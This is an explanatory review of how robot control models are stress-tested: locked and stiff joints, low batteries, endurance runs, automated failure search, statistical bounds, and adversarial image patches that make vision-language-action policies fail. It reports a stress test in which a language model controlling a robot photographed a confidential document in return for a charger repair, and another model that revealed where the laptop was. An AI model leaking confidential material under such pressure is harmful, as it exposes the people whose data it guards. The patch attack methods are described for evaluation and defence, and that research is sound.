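Jo and colleagues impaired the robot's arm rather than its cameras. They ran π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on all four groups of LIBERO tasks with a simulated Panda, a seven-joint arm, with 2,000 runs per condition. With a healthy arm, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 95.8%. With one joint locked for the whole run, success averaged 48.4% for π0.5 and 42.3% for OpenVLA-OFT.

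π0.5's success rates vary widely around the average. The table gives them in percent, with joint 0 at the base of the arm and joint 6 next to the gripper. The last column gives the rates with J-PARC, a learned correction that Jo and colleagues added to the policy.

| Faulty joint | Locked | Friction × 150 | Friction × 300 | Locked, with J-PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 69.4 | 60.5 | 72.2 |
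| 1 | 0.0 | 64.3 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 46.6 | 44.0 | 56.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Average | 48.4 | 61.4 | 55.1 | 55.2 |

Locking joint 1 mostly prevents vertical movement, and the arm can't put a bowl on a plate if it can't lower its gripper. To explain the spread, Jo and colleagues calculated a sensitivity for each joint,

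S = u × κ

where u is the share of the joint's range that it uses in successful healthy runs, and κ is how far the gripper moves when the joint turns by a small angle. A joint matters a lot if the task uses much of its range and each small turn carries the gripper a long way.

It's not clear how much of the drop to 48.4% is due to the policy. Jo and colleagues say that locking joint 1 often makes the task infeasible, so no policy could have done much better there. In Joy's experiment, a simple script did exactly as well as the language model under physical faults, which suggested that the faults were limiting performance. Jo and colleagues had no independent measure of what the damaged arm could still do. Excluding the cases where joint 1 or 3 was locked, which they considered close to infeasible, π0.5's average with a locked joint is 66.7%.

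For some joints, the results with J-PARC give a minimum for the share of runs that were feasible. With joint 2 locked, success rose from 37.5% to 56.1%, so at least 56.1% of runs were feasible, and the policy without J-PARC was failing some of them unnecessarily.

### Why knowing the faulty joint did not help

Jo and colleagues also tried a conventional remedy, constrained inverse kinematics. Inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles needed to put the gripper in a given position. The constrained version keeps the locked joint fixed and searches for angles for the other six joints that bring the gripper as close as possible to the policy's target position. The researchers gave the method exact information about which joint had locked.

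In the comparison that Jo and colleagues report, average success fell slightly, from 48.6% to 46.8%. Success improved only for joint 6, by 2.1 points. They attribute the overall result to the method correcting one step at a time. Each correction brings the gripper nearer to the current target but bends the rest of the arm into postures that were rare in the policy's training data. The next image comes from one of those postures, small errors remain at every step, and the run gradually moves away from the conditions covered in training.

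This seems plausible, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. A planner that considered the whole path might have used the same knowledge much better. The result is evidence against a step-by-step correction, but weaker evidence about the value of a fault detector that can identify the broken joint.

### Friction as a model of wear

Worn bearings and old grease make a joint harder to turn long before it seizes. Jo and colleagues simulated this by multiplying the friction term for one joint by 150, 200 or 300, while leaving the motor's maximum force unchanged. They considered the tasks still feasible because the joint can in principle reach every angle. Average success for π0.5 fell to 61.4%, 57.7% and 55.1%, respectively.

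The results for single joints cast some doubt on that reading. For joints 4, 5 and 6, success at 150 times the normal friction was within about one point of success with the joint locked, and doubling that friction changed almost nothing. The simplest explanation is that the motors in these joints, which are the weaker ones in a Panda, could no longer turn them. If so, those rows of the table effectively repeat the locked-joint test. Joint 1 does behave like a joint that is getting stiffer. Success fell from 64.3% at 150 times normal friction to 34% at 300 times, and was 0% with the joint locked.

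Jo and colleagues give no measurements from worn robots to justify a factor of 150. The multiplier also means little without the starting value, because simulators often start with very low friction, and 150 times that may be a moderate amount. The important quantity is the friction torque in newton-metres compared with the torque the motor can deliver. Commercial controllers can also compensate for moderate friction by raising the torque until the joint reaches its commanded angle, so the friction might not affect the policy. The experiment shows that policies perform badly when a joint barely follows its commands, but not how many years of use would produce such a joint, or whether performance would suffer before a maintenance check found the problem.

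Testing smaller factors, such as 2, 5 and 20, would have revealed more about ordinary wear. Increasing the friction during a run would also have helped, since the policy would then have had to detect a change.

These tests also leave out heat. A hot motor often has to run at lower torque to avoid damage, and heat thins grease, so a hot joint can be both weaker and easier to turn. Jo and colleagues kept the maximum motor force setting in their simulation at its normal value. Lowering it gradually would be an easy first test of overheating.

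### How the learned correction works

J-PARC leaves the original policy unchanged and adds two small networks. The first was trained to identify whether a joint is faulty and which one. It takes the joint movements from the last six steps and outputs a summary of 128 numbers. The second network takes this summary, the arm's current state, the recent commands and the policy's next eight actions. It then adjusts the three numbers in each action that move the gripper through space, leaving the gripper's rotation and the opening and closing of its fingers unchanged.

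To train the second network, Jo and colleagues paired a healthy run with a run in which one joint was locked, both from the same starting position. The healthy run supplied a reference path for the gripper. The target command followed a simple rule:

- If the gripper is within 2 cm of the next point on the reference path, keep the policy's command.
- If it is farther away, aim at that point instead, with a step length based on the policy's own.

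The network learned to predict the difference between this target and the policy's command. That difference is zero near the healthy path, which is probably why J-PARC did not hurt a healthy arm's performance (97% success against 96.6%).

When a joint was locked, J-PARC raised π0.5's average from 48.4% to 55.2% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 42.3% to 46.8%. Most of π0.5's gain came from joints 0 and 2, while joints 1 and 3 barely changed. Jo and colleagues trained only on locked joints, but J-PARC also helped with friction, raising π0.5's average from 61.4% to 66.6% at the 150-fold setting. This generalisation is less surprising if high friction in the wrist effectively locks it, though joint 2 also improved, from 46.6% to 63%.

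A version without the fault summary or the history of recent commands raised success from 66.7% to 71.1%, averaged over the five joints used in training. Adding the summary brought it to 72.3%, and adding the history brought it to 76.2%. Recognising the faulty joint therefore added only about one percentage point, and most of the benefit came from learning where the gripper should be and seeing what recent commands had done.

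That dependence on a known path for each task is also the main weakness, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation. They trained a separate correction network for each group of LIBERO tasks, using reference runs of those tasks. A home robot with a stiff shoulder would have no fault-free run to copy when given a new task.

With joint 4 or joint 5 locked on a real WidowX AI arm, the unaided π0.5 policy failed every trial of putting an object in a bowl. With J-PARC, it succeeded in most trials. In the simulation, locking the Panda arm's joints 4 and 5 did the least harm, but those joints are not equivalent to the WidowX's. The WidowX also has six joints to the Panda's seven, so it is less able to work around a locked one.

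Jo and colleagues report success rates but not contacts, forces or dropped objects. This is a serious gap because J-PARC steers a damaged arm back onto a healthy arm's path. With one joint unable to turn, the elbow may swing through a different part of the room even while the gripper follows the old path. Given the results of the camera study, we can't assume that the runs that succeeded because of J-PARC were also gentle.

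### Low batteries and language models

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot with a low battery. The researchers, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The model chose among actions such as driving, turning, taking a photo, sending a message and returning to the charging dock. The benchmark's six tasks build up to delivering butter in an office. With five runs per task, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, while people steering the same robot through a web interface completed 95%.

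The robot had enough charge in the tests that produced those scores. In a separate stress test, the researchers let the battery run low, led the models to believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on a colleague's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture. GPT-5 did not send one, but it told the person asking where the open laptop was.

The test can't show that a low battery weakened the models' safeguards, because Sharrock and colleagues report no comparison with a full battery. In the exchanges they print, nobody offers to repair the charger. A colleague just asks the robot to go to a desk and describe what is there, and the models might have done the same at full charge. In its own post about the work, *LLM robots can't pass butter*, Andon Labs adds that Claude's picture was very blurry and doubts that the model understood it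 to be confidential.

The idea for the test came from an accident during development. The battery was running out, the dock malfunctioned, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept trying to connect. After more than twenty attempts, its output had turned into pages of mock error messages, notes from a therapy session and a musical about docking. The start of the log is more useful to an engineer than the comedy that made the incident well known. In its first two answers, the model reported that docking had timed out at 19% battery and recommended that a person check the dock. The control program kept replying with the same instruction to redock.

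A simple rule to call a person after the second failure would have ended the episode there. The later answers repeat identical battery level, voltage and current readings, so the model may have been copying an old reading instead of taking a new one. Andon Labs could not reproduce the behavior with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but went no further.

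The completion rate also leaves out more ordinary dangers, just as LIBERO's success rate doesn't record a bumped glass. During testing, a model approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning, misjudged the movement and drove the robot over the edge.

The models in Butter-Bench are now more than a year old. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tests much newer ones as robot controllers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and these may respond quite differently to a failing charger. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) has a design better suited to testing this. It gives a language model controlling a humanoid scripted commands and artificial readings for battery level, camera status and distance to a person, so testers can change the battery reading and keep everything else the same. A second stage adds simulated tool failures and delays, and a third uses a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

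An artificial battery reading tests only the model's decisions, not the physical effects of low voltage, which can weaken the motors or make a computer restart. How much an empty battery matters also depends on where the robot is. For example, a robotaxi that runs out of charge in traffic is a bigger problem than an office robot stuck at its dock.

### Endurance runs

A company can also run its robots until something breaks, instead of injecting a fault. The best-known example is a May 2026 livestream in which humanoids made by the American company Figure sorted packages. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* places the test at Figure's own headquarters. Figure had planned to run it for eight hours, but chief executive Brett Adcock claimed more than 24 hours "without failure", according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop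 in 24/7 Demo*. Noqta (2026) later gave the company's figures as 200 hours and about 249,560 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds.

The 200-hour run is an impressive demonstration of throughput, but the robots took turns while others charged, so no single robot worked the full 200 hours. Particle.news' *Figure AI Pushes Humanoid Robots to 40+ Hours in Livestreamed Warehouse Test* also describes robots that detected problems, walked off for maintenance and were replaced. This is good design for a warehouse because the line keeps moving, but a study of wear would need to count each of those departures, which the "zero failures" figure leaves out.

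The livestream and the company's totals also omit most of the data needed to test machine fatigue. A useful record would include each robot's running hours, joint temperatures and reason for leaving the line, along with dropped packages and unplanned contacts. Friction measurements on the same joints before and after the run would be especially valuable, because researchers like Jo and colleagues could then replace the factor of 150 with a measured value.

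## Searching for failures and estimating how often they happen

Testers who write their own list of scenes include only the problems they think of. Many failures need a combination of conditions that nobody would think to list, such as a dark mug lying on its side near the edge of a table in evening light. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that ordinary random testing isn't much better, because most of the scenes it tries can be uneventful. Suppose a robot fails in one everyday scene out of 1,000. In 50 random scenes, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, so roughly 19 out of 20 test teams would report no failures.

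Automated search finds failures much faster than this. It does not reveal how often they would happen in use, which takes a separate calculation.

### How a search works

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe the general method in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The tester first defines everything the search may change in a scene, such as the position of a mug or the brightness of a lamp. The tester then sets a safety rule, for example that the gripper never touches the glass, and a score that measures how far each run stayed from breaking the rule. An optimisation program runs some scenes and uses their scores to propose new scenes that it predicts will be harder.

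For collisions, testers usually measure the miss distance, which is the closest two objects came to each other. If the gripper passes 20 centimetres from the glass in one run and 2 centimetres in another, a pass/fail check gives both runs the same result, but the miss distance shows that the second scene is the better one to vary. For rules with several parts, testers can use a number called robustness, which is positive while the system keeps the rule, shrinks as the system gets close to breaking it, and turns negative once it does. One problem with robustness is that a variable measured in large numbers can hide changes in the others.

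The search can also get stuck at a scene whose neighbours all look safer, even though a much worse scene exists elsewhere. One remedy, simulated annealing, sometimes moves to a safer scene anyway, with probability

exp(−β(c′ − c))

where c is the cost of the current scene, c′ the cost of the new one and β a setting that makes such moves rarer as it increases.

A search that minimizes a cost function may return a scene that would never occur in a real kitchen. Corso and colleagues therefore distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A very unlikely failure can still help an engineer find a bug, but it adds almost nothing to the failure rate.

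### FATE-VLA: learning which scenes fail

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) applied a search to four vision-language-action models in SimplerEnv, a robot simulator. The researchers tested only picking up an object, because models had done best on that task in earlier studies. The search could choose one of seven objects, including an apple, a spoon and a drinks can, and vary its position and orientation. Each search ran 200 scenes, and the researchers repeated it ten times.

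In the version called Weighted_RF, the program starts by generating random candidate scenes and running the one most unlike those it has already tried. Once it has seen at least one success and one failure, it trains a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees (150 here), to predict failure from the object, position and orientation. From then on it gives each candidate the score

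α × P(failure) + (1 − α) × d

where P(failure) is the forest's prediction and d, scaled from 0 to 1, is the distance to the nearest scene already tried. The weight α is i/200 at scene i, up to a maximum of 0.85, so the search explores early and concentrates on likely failures later. The program runs the candidate with the highest score, retrains the forest and starts again.

The table gives the median percentage of scenes in which each model failed. "Most different" means choosing scenes by distance alone, and the last column gives the result for the best of four guided versions.

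| Model | Random | Most different | Best guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

Picking the best version after seeing the results makes the method look slightly better than it is, but even the weakest guided version beat random testing by at least 11 percentage points on the first three models. Choosing varied scenes without predicting failure helped very little.

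The same GR00T model had a success rate of 64.4% on one mix of scenes and 34.7% on another. Kanwal and colleagues describe this as a drop, but only the mix of scenes had changed.

I also hesitate to call this a test of finding rare failures, since every model already failed in more than a third of random scenes. The forest learns from pass/fail labels, not near misses, so it can't guide the search until the first failure. If a robot failed once in 10,000 scenes, 200 random scenes would contain no failure 98% of the time, and the guided search would probably never begin.

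### Eva-VLA: making ordinary conditions as bad as possible

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, used a graded score, which can guide a search before anything has failed. They ran separate searches over three kinds of change to LIBERO's simulated tasks:

- the rotation of an important object, with three angles
- a light, with two coordinates, a radius and an intensity
- the place on the table of a printed image such as a barcode, with two coordinates

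The score compares the arm's commands with those from an undisturbed run:

score = −Σ cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ) + λF

Here aᵢ is the normal command at step i, a′ᵢ is the command in the altered scene, and F is 1 if the task fails and 0 otherwise. The score rises as the commands turn away from their normal direction. This change in direction is a rough measure of closeness to failure, because an arm can often complete a task by another route. Liu and colleagues made λ large so that a failure raises the score more than any harmless detour.

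The optimiser, CMA-ES, draws ten settings from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the most damaging ones. It does this for 50 rounds, trying 500 settings in total. The table shows failure rates in percent, averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, with random settings before the slash and settings from the search after it.

| Model | No change | Rotation | Light | Printed image |
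|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56 / 83 | 38 / 63 | 33 / 71 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42 / 68 | 26 / 48 | 21 / 56 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 / 88 | 12.5 / 34.5 | 14.3 / 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35 / 86 | 5 / 12 | 12 / 46 |

Changing the light had little effect on π0.5, even after a search for lighting that would make it fail, but rotating objects made it fail almost as often as UniVLA. Some of the rotation failures may not reflect a weakness in the policy, because the search could turn objects to any angle, including upside down, and some of those positions may make the task impossible for any controller with that gripper.

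The dangerous conditions can be narrow. In a further test on one group of tasks, π0.5 failed 98% of the time with rotations drawn from the distribution the search had found. When Liu and colleagues made that distribution ten times wider, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as with random rotations.

After further training on the harmful scenes found by the search, π0.5's worst-case failure rate fell from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotation and from 45.5% to 24.3% for printed images, while its failure rate in unchanged scenes rose only from 4% to 5%. Liu and colleagues also produced all three kinds of failure on a real robot arm. Searches that design the printed pattern itself should be grouped with deliberate attacks.

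Most of the models in these two studies are now old. OpenVLA and π0 date from 2024, and OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, π0.5 and EO-1 from 2025. GR00T-N1.6 is newer, but NVIDIA has since released N1.7. The failure rates may not hold for current robots, though the search methods would work on a newer model without modification.

### Testing without a correct answer

A search needs a way to decide whether a run went well, which software testers call a test oracle. Somebody normally has to write an oracle, such as LIBERO's On(bowl, plate), for each task. *MANGO* (2026) points out that a check of the final state gives the same result for every failed run, however far the robot got, so it generates more detailed checks automatically from the instruction.

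Metamorphic testing needs no correct answer in advance, because it compares two runs. If a tester changes "pick the apple" to "grab the apple", the arm should move in much the same way, and a large difference suggests a problem even if nobody has defined the right movement. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, write the rule as

d(T, T′) ≤ δ

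where T and T′ are the gripper's paths before and after the change and δ is the allowed difference. Their distance d is the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, neither ever turning back, it is the shortest leash that would let both finish.

The tests included three changes that should not affect what the robot does: a synonym, a different brightness, and an extra object ten centimetres from the target. Telling the robot not to do the task, or moving the target, should change what it does. These two changes catch robots that keep behaving the same way when they shouldn't, as with the memorised movements that Zhou and colleagues found.

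The study covered five models and two simulated robots. It began with 1,864 runs that had passed the ordinary check and made five altered versions of each, for 9,320 altered runs in total. The table counts the altered runs that failed the ordinary check, broke the metamorphic rule, or did both.

| Threshold δ | Ordinary check only | Metamorphic rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
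| 20 cm | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 30 cm | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

These counts largely depend on the choice of threshold. Valle and colleagues set the three thresholds near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the differences they had seen in a preliminary analysis, so roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of pairs should exceed them. In the results, 77%, 48% and 25% of pairs broke a rule.

Two experts watched videos of a sample of 192 failures and described what the robots did wrong. The ordinary check mostly caught unfinished tasks, while the metamorphic rules often caught roundabout paths, unstable movements and collisions.

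Still, breaking a metamorphic rule isn't always a failure. The extra object caused the most violations in most comparisons, and an arm that steers around something ten centimetres from its target may be behaving sensibly. Some policies also act partly at random, so testers could run the unchanged scene twice to see how much the path varies, then set δ above that.

### What a clean record can prove

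Ten successes in ten trials, like π0.5's fault-free record on Suh and colleagues' real arm, sound reassuring. If the robot's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of ten successes is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A robot that fails 26% of the time would still complete ten trials without a failure about one time in 20. After ten trials with no failures, 26% is therefore the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The general formula is 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of trials and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive it in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect.

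Small samples remain common in robotics. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports results from ten trials each and lists the range of success rates compatible with each possible number of successes. For ten out of ten, the range is 72% to 100%. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 28% instead of 26%, because the interval is two-sided and uses a different formula. The simplest textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate. With no failures this margin is zero, which would wrongly imply that ten trials had proved the robot perfect. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses exact limits for this reason.

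For larger n there is a shortcut. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, the exact formula requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

trials, all without a failure. At two minutes per trial, including the time to reset the scene, that is about 1,000 hours, or six weeks around the clock. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 trials. The robot also has to be considerably better than the claim to have a decent chance of passing. If it really fails once in 30,000 trials, it has only a 37% chance of completing 29,956 without a failure.

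Comparing two robot policies also takes many trials, even when failures are common. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate requires about 356 trials of each policy. Tests that allow researchers to stop early can reduce the number of trials by up to about a third.

All these numbers assume independent trials, but robot trials often share a room, an operator or a set of objects. Suppose a company runs 30,000 trials in 30 kitchens, and whether the robot fails depends entirely on the kitchen. The company then has only 30 independent results, so if it sees no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, not 0.01%. Repeating a deterministic simulation has the same problem, as with Joy's five identical runs.

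### From the search to ordinary use

A search deliberately picks bad scenes, so its failure rate is higher than the rate in use, often by a large factor. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in use and q(x) its probability in the test. Corso and colleagues give the estimate as

P = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where N is the number of runs and the sum covers only the runs that failed. A failure in a scene that the test chose 50 times as often as it occurs in use counts for one fiftieth.

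Suppose a home robot picks up bowls. In use, 99% of the bowls stand upright and 1% lie on their side. An earlier search showed that bowls on their side cause trouble, so the testers use them in half of the trials.

| | Upright | On its side |
|---|---|---|
| Share in use, p | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Share in the test, q | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight, p/q | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Trials | 100 | 100 |
| Failures | 0 | 60 |

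The raw failure rate is 60/200, or 30%. The corrected estimate is 60 × 0.02 / 200 = 0.6%, as expected from a 60% failure rate in 1% of cases.

Suppose the testers had the wrong p, and 10% of the bowls in real homes lie on their side. The weight for those bowls should have been 0.2, which raises the estimate to 6%, so the true rate is ten times the reported one. The testers ran every trial correctly and could not have detected the mistake from the results. Testers have to get p(x) from experts or from data on real use, and it can change when a company sells the robot to a different kind of household. DNV therefore describes such guarantees as conditional on both the assumed operating conditions and the simulator.

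Another weakness of the example is that the search makes the estimate precise for the rare scenes but leaves considerable doubt about the common ones. One failure with an upright bowl would add 1.98/200, or about one percentage point, to the estimated failure rate, which is more than all 60 other failures combined. By the 3/n rule, 100 trials with upright bowls and no failures still allow a failure rate of up to about 3% for those scenes.

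Weighting also cannot recover failures in scenes that the test never samples, such as dark rooms if q(x) is zero for them. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by drawing a share α of the scenes from the region where failures seem likely and the rest from ordinary use. Every scene that occurs in use then has some chance of appearing in the test, and no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

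They tried this on a simulated car that has to brake behind another car. A simple model that assumed hard braking had labelled a set of starting distances and speeds as safe. With gentler braking, the car crashed from 0.845% of those starting points, nearly all of them close to the edge of the set. The weighted estimate converged on the true rate much faster than the estimate from ordinary random sampling.

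The gain was small for a simulated drone that had to stay within a height range. The drone's state has twelve dimensions, and the learned map of the failure region missed some of the failures. After a million runs, the weighted method gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate and the ordinary method gave 1.43%, when the true rate was about 1.37%. The method generally gets harder to use with more variables, and a cluttered kitchen has far more than twelve. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of variables unless the testers choose q well.

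The failure rates published in FATE-VLA and Eva-VLA can't be converted directly into failure rates in real use, because neither study specifies p(x), the probability of encountering scene x, for real homes or workplaces. FATE-VLA also changes its selection rule after every run, so its sampling distribution q(x) is hard to write down. Dietrich and colleagues avoid that problem by searching first, then fixing q(x) and drawing new scenes from it for the estimate.

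### When the simulator is wrong

Even with correct weights, the estimated failure rate can be wrong if the simulated robot succeeds where the real one would fail. Simulators get lighting and surface textures wrong, and they poorly model friction and contact, which matter a great deal for grasping. Running millions of simulations can make the estimate very precise, but it doesn't correct these errors.

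Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, reply that testers can measure the error by running some scenes both in simulation and on the real robot. In its simplest form, their estimate is

real success ≈ average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

A robot might succeed in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. If, in 60 scenes run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 85% of the time in simulation but 75% in reality, subtracting the 10-point gap gives a corrected estimate of 70%. The uncertainty depends on how much the gap varies between pairs, so a simulator that is always too optimistic by the same amount adds little uncertainty.

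The researchers tested the method on a real Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, and scored each trial from 0 to 1 with partial credit. One policy had been trained only to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on the other objects. Its simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72, and adding 700 simulated objects to 60 paired ones narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. By the researchers' count, getting an interval that narrow from real trials alone would have taken over 25% more of them.

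The method also shows when simulated runs don't help. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 with objects at four starting positions, and the saving was about 20%. Without the fourth position, which was harder than the others in both simulation and reality, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulated runs gave no benefit. Combining easy and hard conditions can make a simulator look more informative about any particular scene than it is.

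A saving of a fifth or a quarter helps when estimating an average score, but it isn't enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000. If the real robot never fails in 60 paired scenes where the simulated one succeeds, then by the 3/n rule, such hidden failures could still occur in about 5% of scenes. More simulation can't lower that limit. Lowering it to 0.01% would again take about 30,000 real trials, unless the testers assume something about where the simulator goes wrong.

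## Physical trials with deliberate interference

In a fault-injection test, the disturbance imitates an accident, such as a camera that freezes. In an attack trial, the tester plays someone who wants the robot to fail, and picks the disturbance that makes it fail most often. If f(x) is the chance that the robot fails under disturbance x, then

failure rate with accidental faults = Σ p(x) f(x)

failure rate under attack = max f(x), for x in B

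where p(x) is the probability that x occurs in use and B is the set of disturbances that the attacker can cause.

Like an automated search, an attack trial can't show how often robots will fail in use, because that also depends on how many people want to attack them and how hard they try. The measured failure rate is only a lower limit on the highest rate an attacker could cause, since a more skilful attacker might find a worse disturbance.

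### What a fair trial has to specify

A failure rate under attack means little unless the tester has specified the threat model, which is what the attacker knows and can do. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) has an unusually clear one. The attacker may place one patch of limited size, with any picture on it, in the robot's view, but can't alter the model, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. An attacker with white-box access can also inspect the policy and calculate how each change to the patch affects the robot's commands, while one with black-box access can only submit images and instructions to the policy and see the actions it returns.

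The threat model should also limit the size of the disturbance, because larger disturbances usually do more harm. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Hui Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked a policy that normally succeeded in 97% of LIBERO's simulated tasks. Success fell to about 80% with a patch covering 3% of the image, and to 21% with one covering 10%.

A fair trial needs two controls, one with no disturbance and one with a disturbance of the same size that isn't designed to cause failure. In *VLAGuard* (2026), OpenVLA failed 23.2% of LIBERO tasks with nothing added to the image, 49.5% with a random patch and 100% with a patch made to mislead it. About a third of the misleading patch's effect therefore came from the presence of any patch.

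The harmless control isn't standardised, though. Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues also tested OpenVLA on LIBERO in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), and a patch of random noise raised its failure rate only from 23.5% to 28.3%. They placed the patch where it hid neither the objects nor the robot, which may explain much of the difference.

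### Patches made with inside knowledge

In a study presented at the computer vision conference ICCV 2025, Taowen Wang and colleagues used white-box access to OpenVLA to design small, colourful patches that push the arm's commands away from the correct ones. Their strongest patch made OpenVLA fail every simulated task. It also worked on versions of OpenVLA trained on other groups of LIBERO tasks.

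They measured the change in the commands as well as the failures. For each part of the command under attack,

normalised discrepancy = change in the command ÷ largest possible change

One patch changed a single part of the command by an average of 21% of the largest possible change, and 99.8% of tasks failed. A moderate error can evidently ruin a task if it recurs at every step. When the patch targeted a rotation that most tasks hardly needed, 67.6% of tasks failed.

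Taowen Wang and colleagues ran real trials on a UR10e arm, with tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. The arm failed in 43 of 100 trials with a patch in view. The study's tables labelled "physical" instead give simulator results for patches designed on real-world images.

The trials included only tasks that the robot had completed without the patch, but a robot that succeeds once may still fail the next time. If it normally succeeded in 80% of attempts, about 20 of the 43 failures would have happened without the patch. The paper also reports no real-arm trials with a noise patch, so the attack itself probably added less than 43 percentage points to the failure rate.

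Part of the gap between 100% and 43% comes from how the simulator tests worked. Software pasted the patch into every image at the same place, without tilting it. A camera captures a real patch at an angle and in whatever light the room has. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists distance, objects in the way, the robot's own motion and automatic camera exposure as other conditions that a physical attack has to survive. According to Hui Lu and colleagues, real scenes also have more clutter and motion blur, and a real robot's path smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for bad commands.

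The effect doesn't always shrink this much. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who sees only the beginning of a run and must then use one patch for the rest of it. This attacker still needs some information from inside the model. The attacker made OpenVLA fail in 73–91% of simulated runs after seeing 30 steps, and in 33–83% after seeing 10, depending on the group of tasks.

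Those percentages are hard to compare with those in other studies. The paper defines them as the share of attacked runs that failed, and it lists an older attack at only 12% on LIBERO's long tasks. But in Taowen Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed 46% of those tasks with no patch. Perhaps the percentages cover only runs that succeed when undisturbed.

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues used a printed patch 18 centimetres square to interfere with a real robot arm. The patch cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. With 50 trials per condition, chance can't explain drops this large. However, the patch stood on a rigid support facing the camera, so it didn't have to work at an angle, and the trials didn't include a harmless board for comparison. Since a random patch doubled OpenVLA's failure rate in *VLAGuard*,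 the board alone could account for some of the effect.

### Patches against unknown models

An attacker without access to a robot's policy can design a patch on a different model and hope it transfers. In a study that appeared at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, Hui Lu and colleagues designed patches on OpenVLA and tested them on other models in the LIBERO simulator. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

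| Model under attack | No patch | Patch designed on simulated images | Patch designed on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA itself | 76.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four groups | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group | 97 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92 | 86 | 83.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained OpenVLA, so the two can share weaknesses. π0 has a different architecture and learned from different data, and its success rate fell by only 6 to 8.5 percentage points. Each figure comes from 400 runs, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. But earlier attack patches had already left π0 with success rates between 88.5% and 93.5%, so the new patch design lowered the rate by only a few points more than they did.

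Taowen Wang and colleagues had found similarly weak transfer to LLaRA, another robot model. Their most effective patches raised its failure rate by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on task difficulty.

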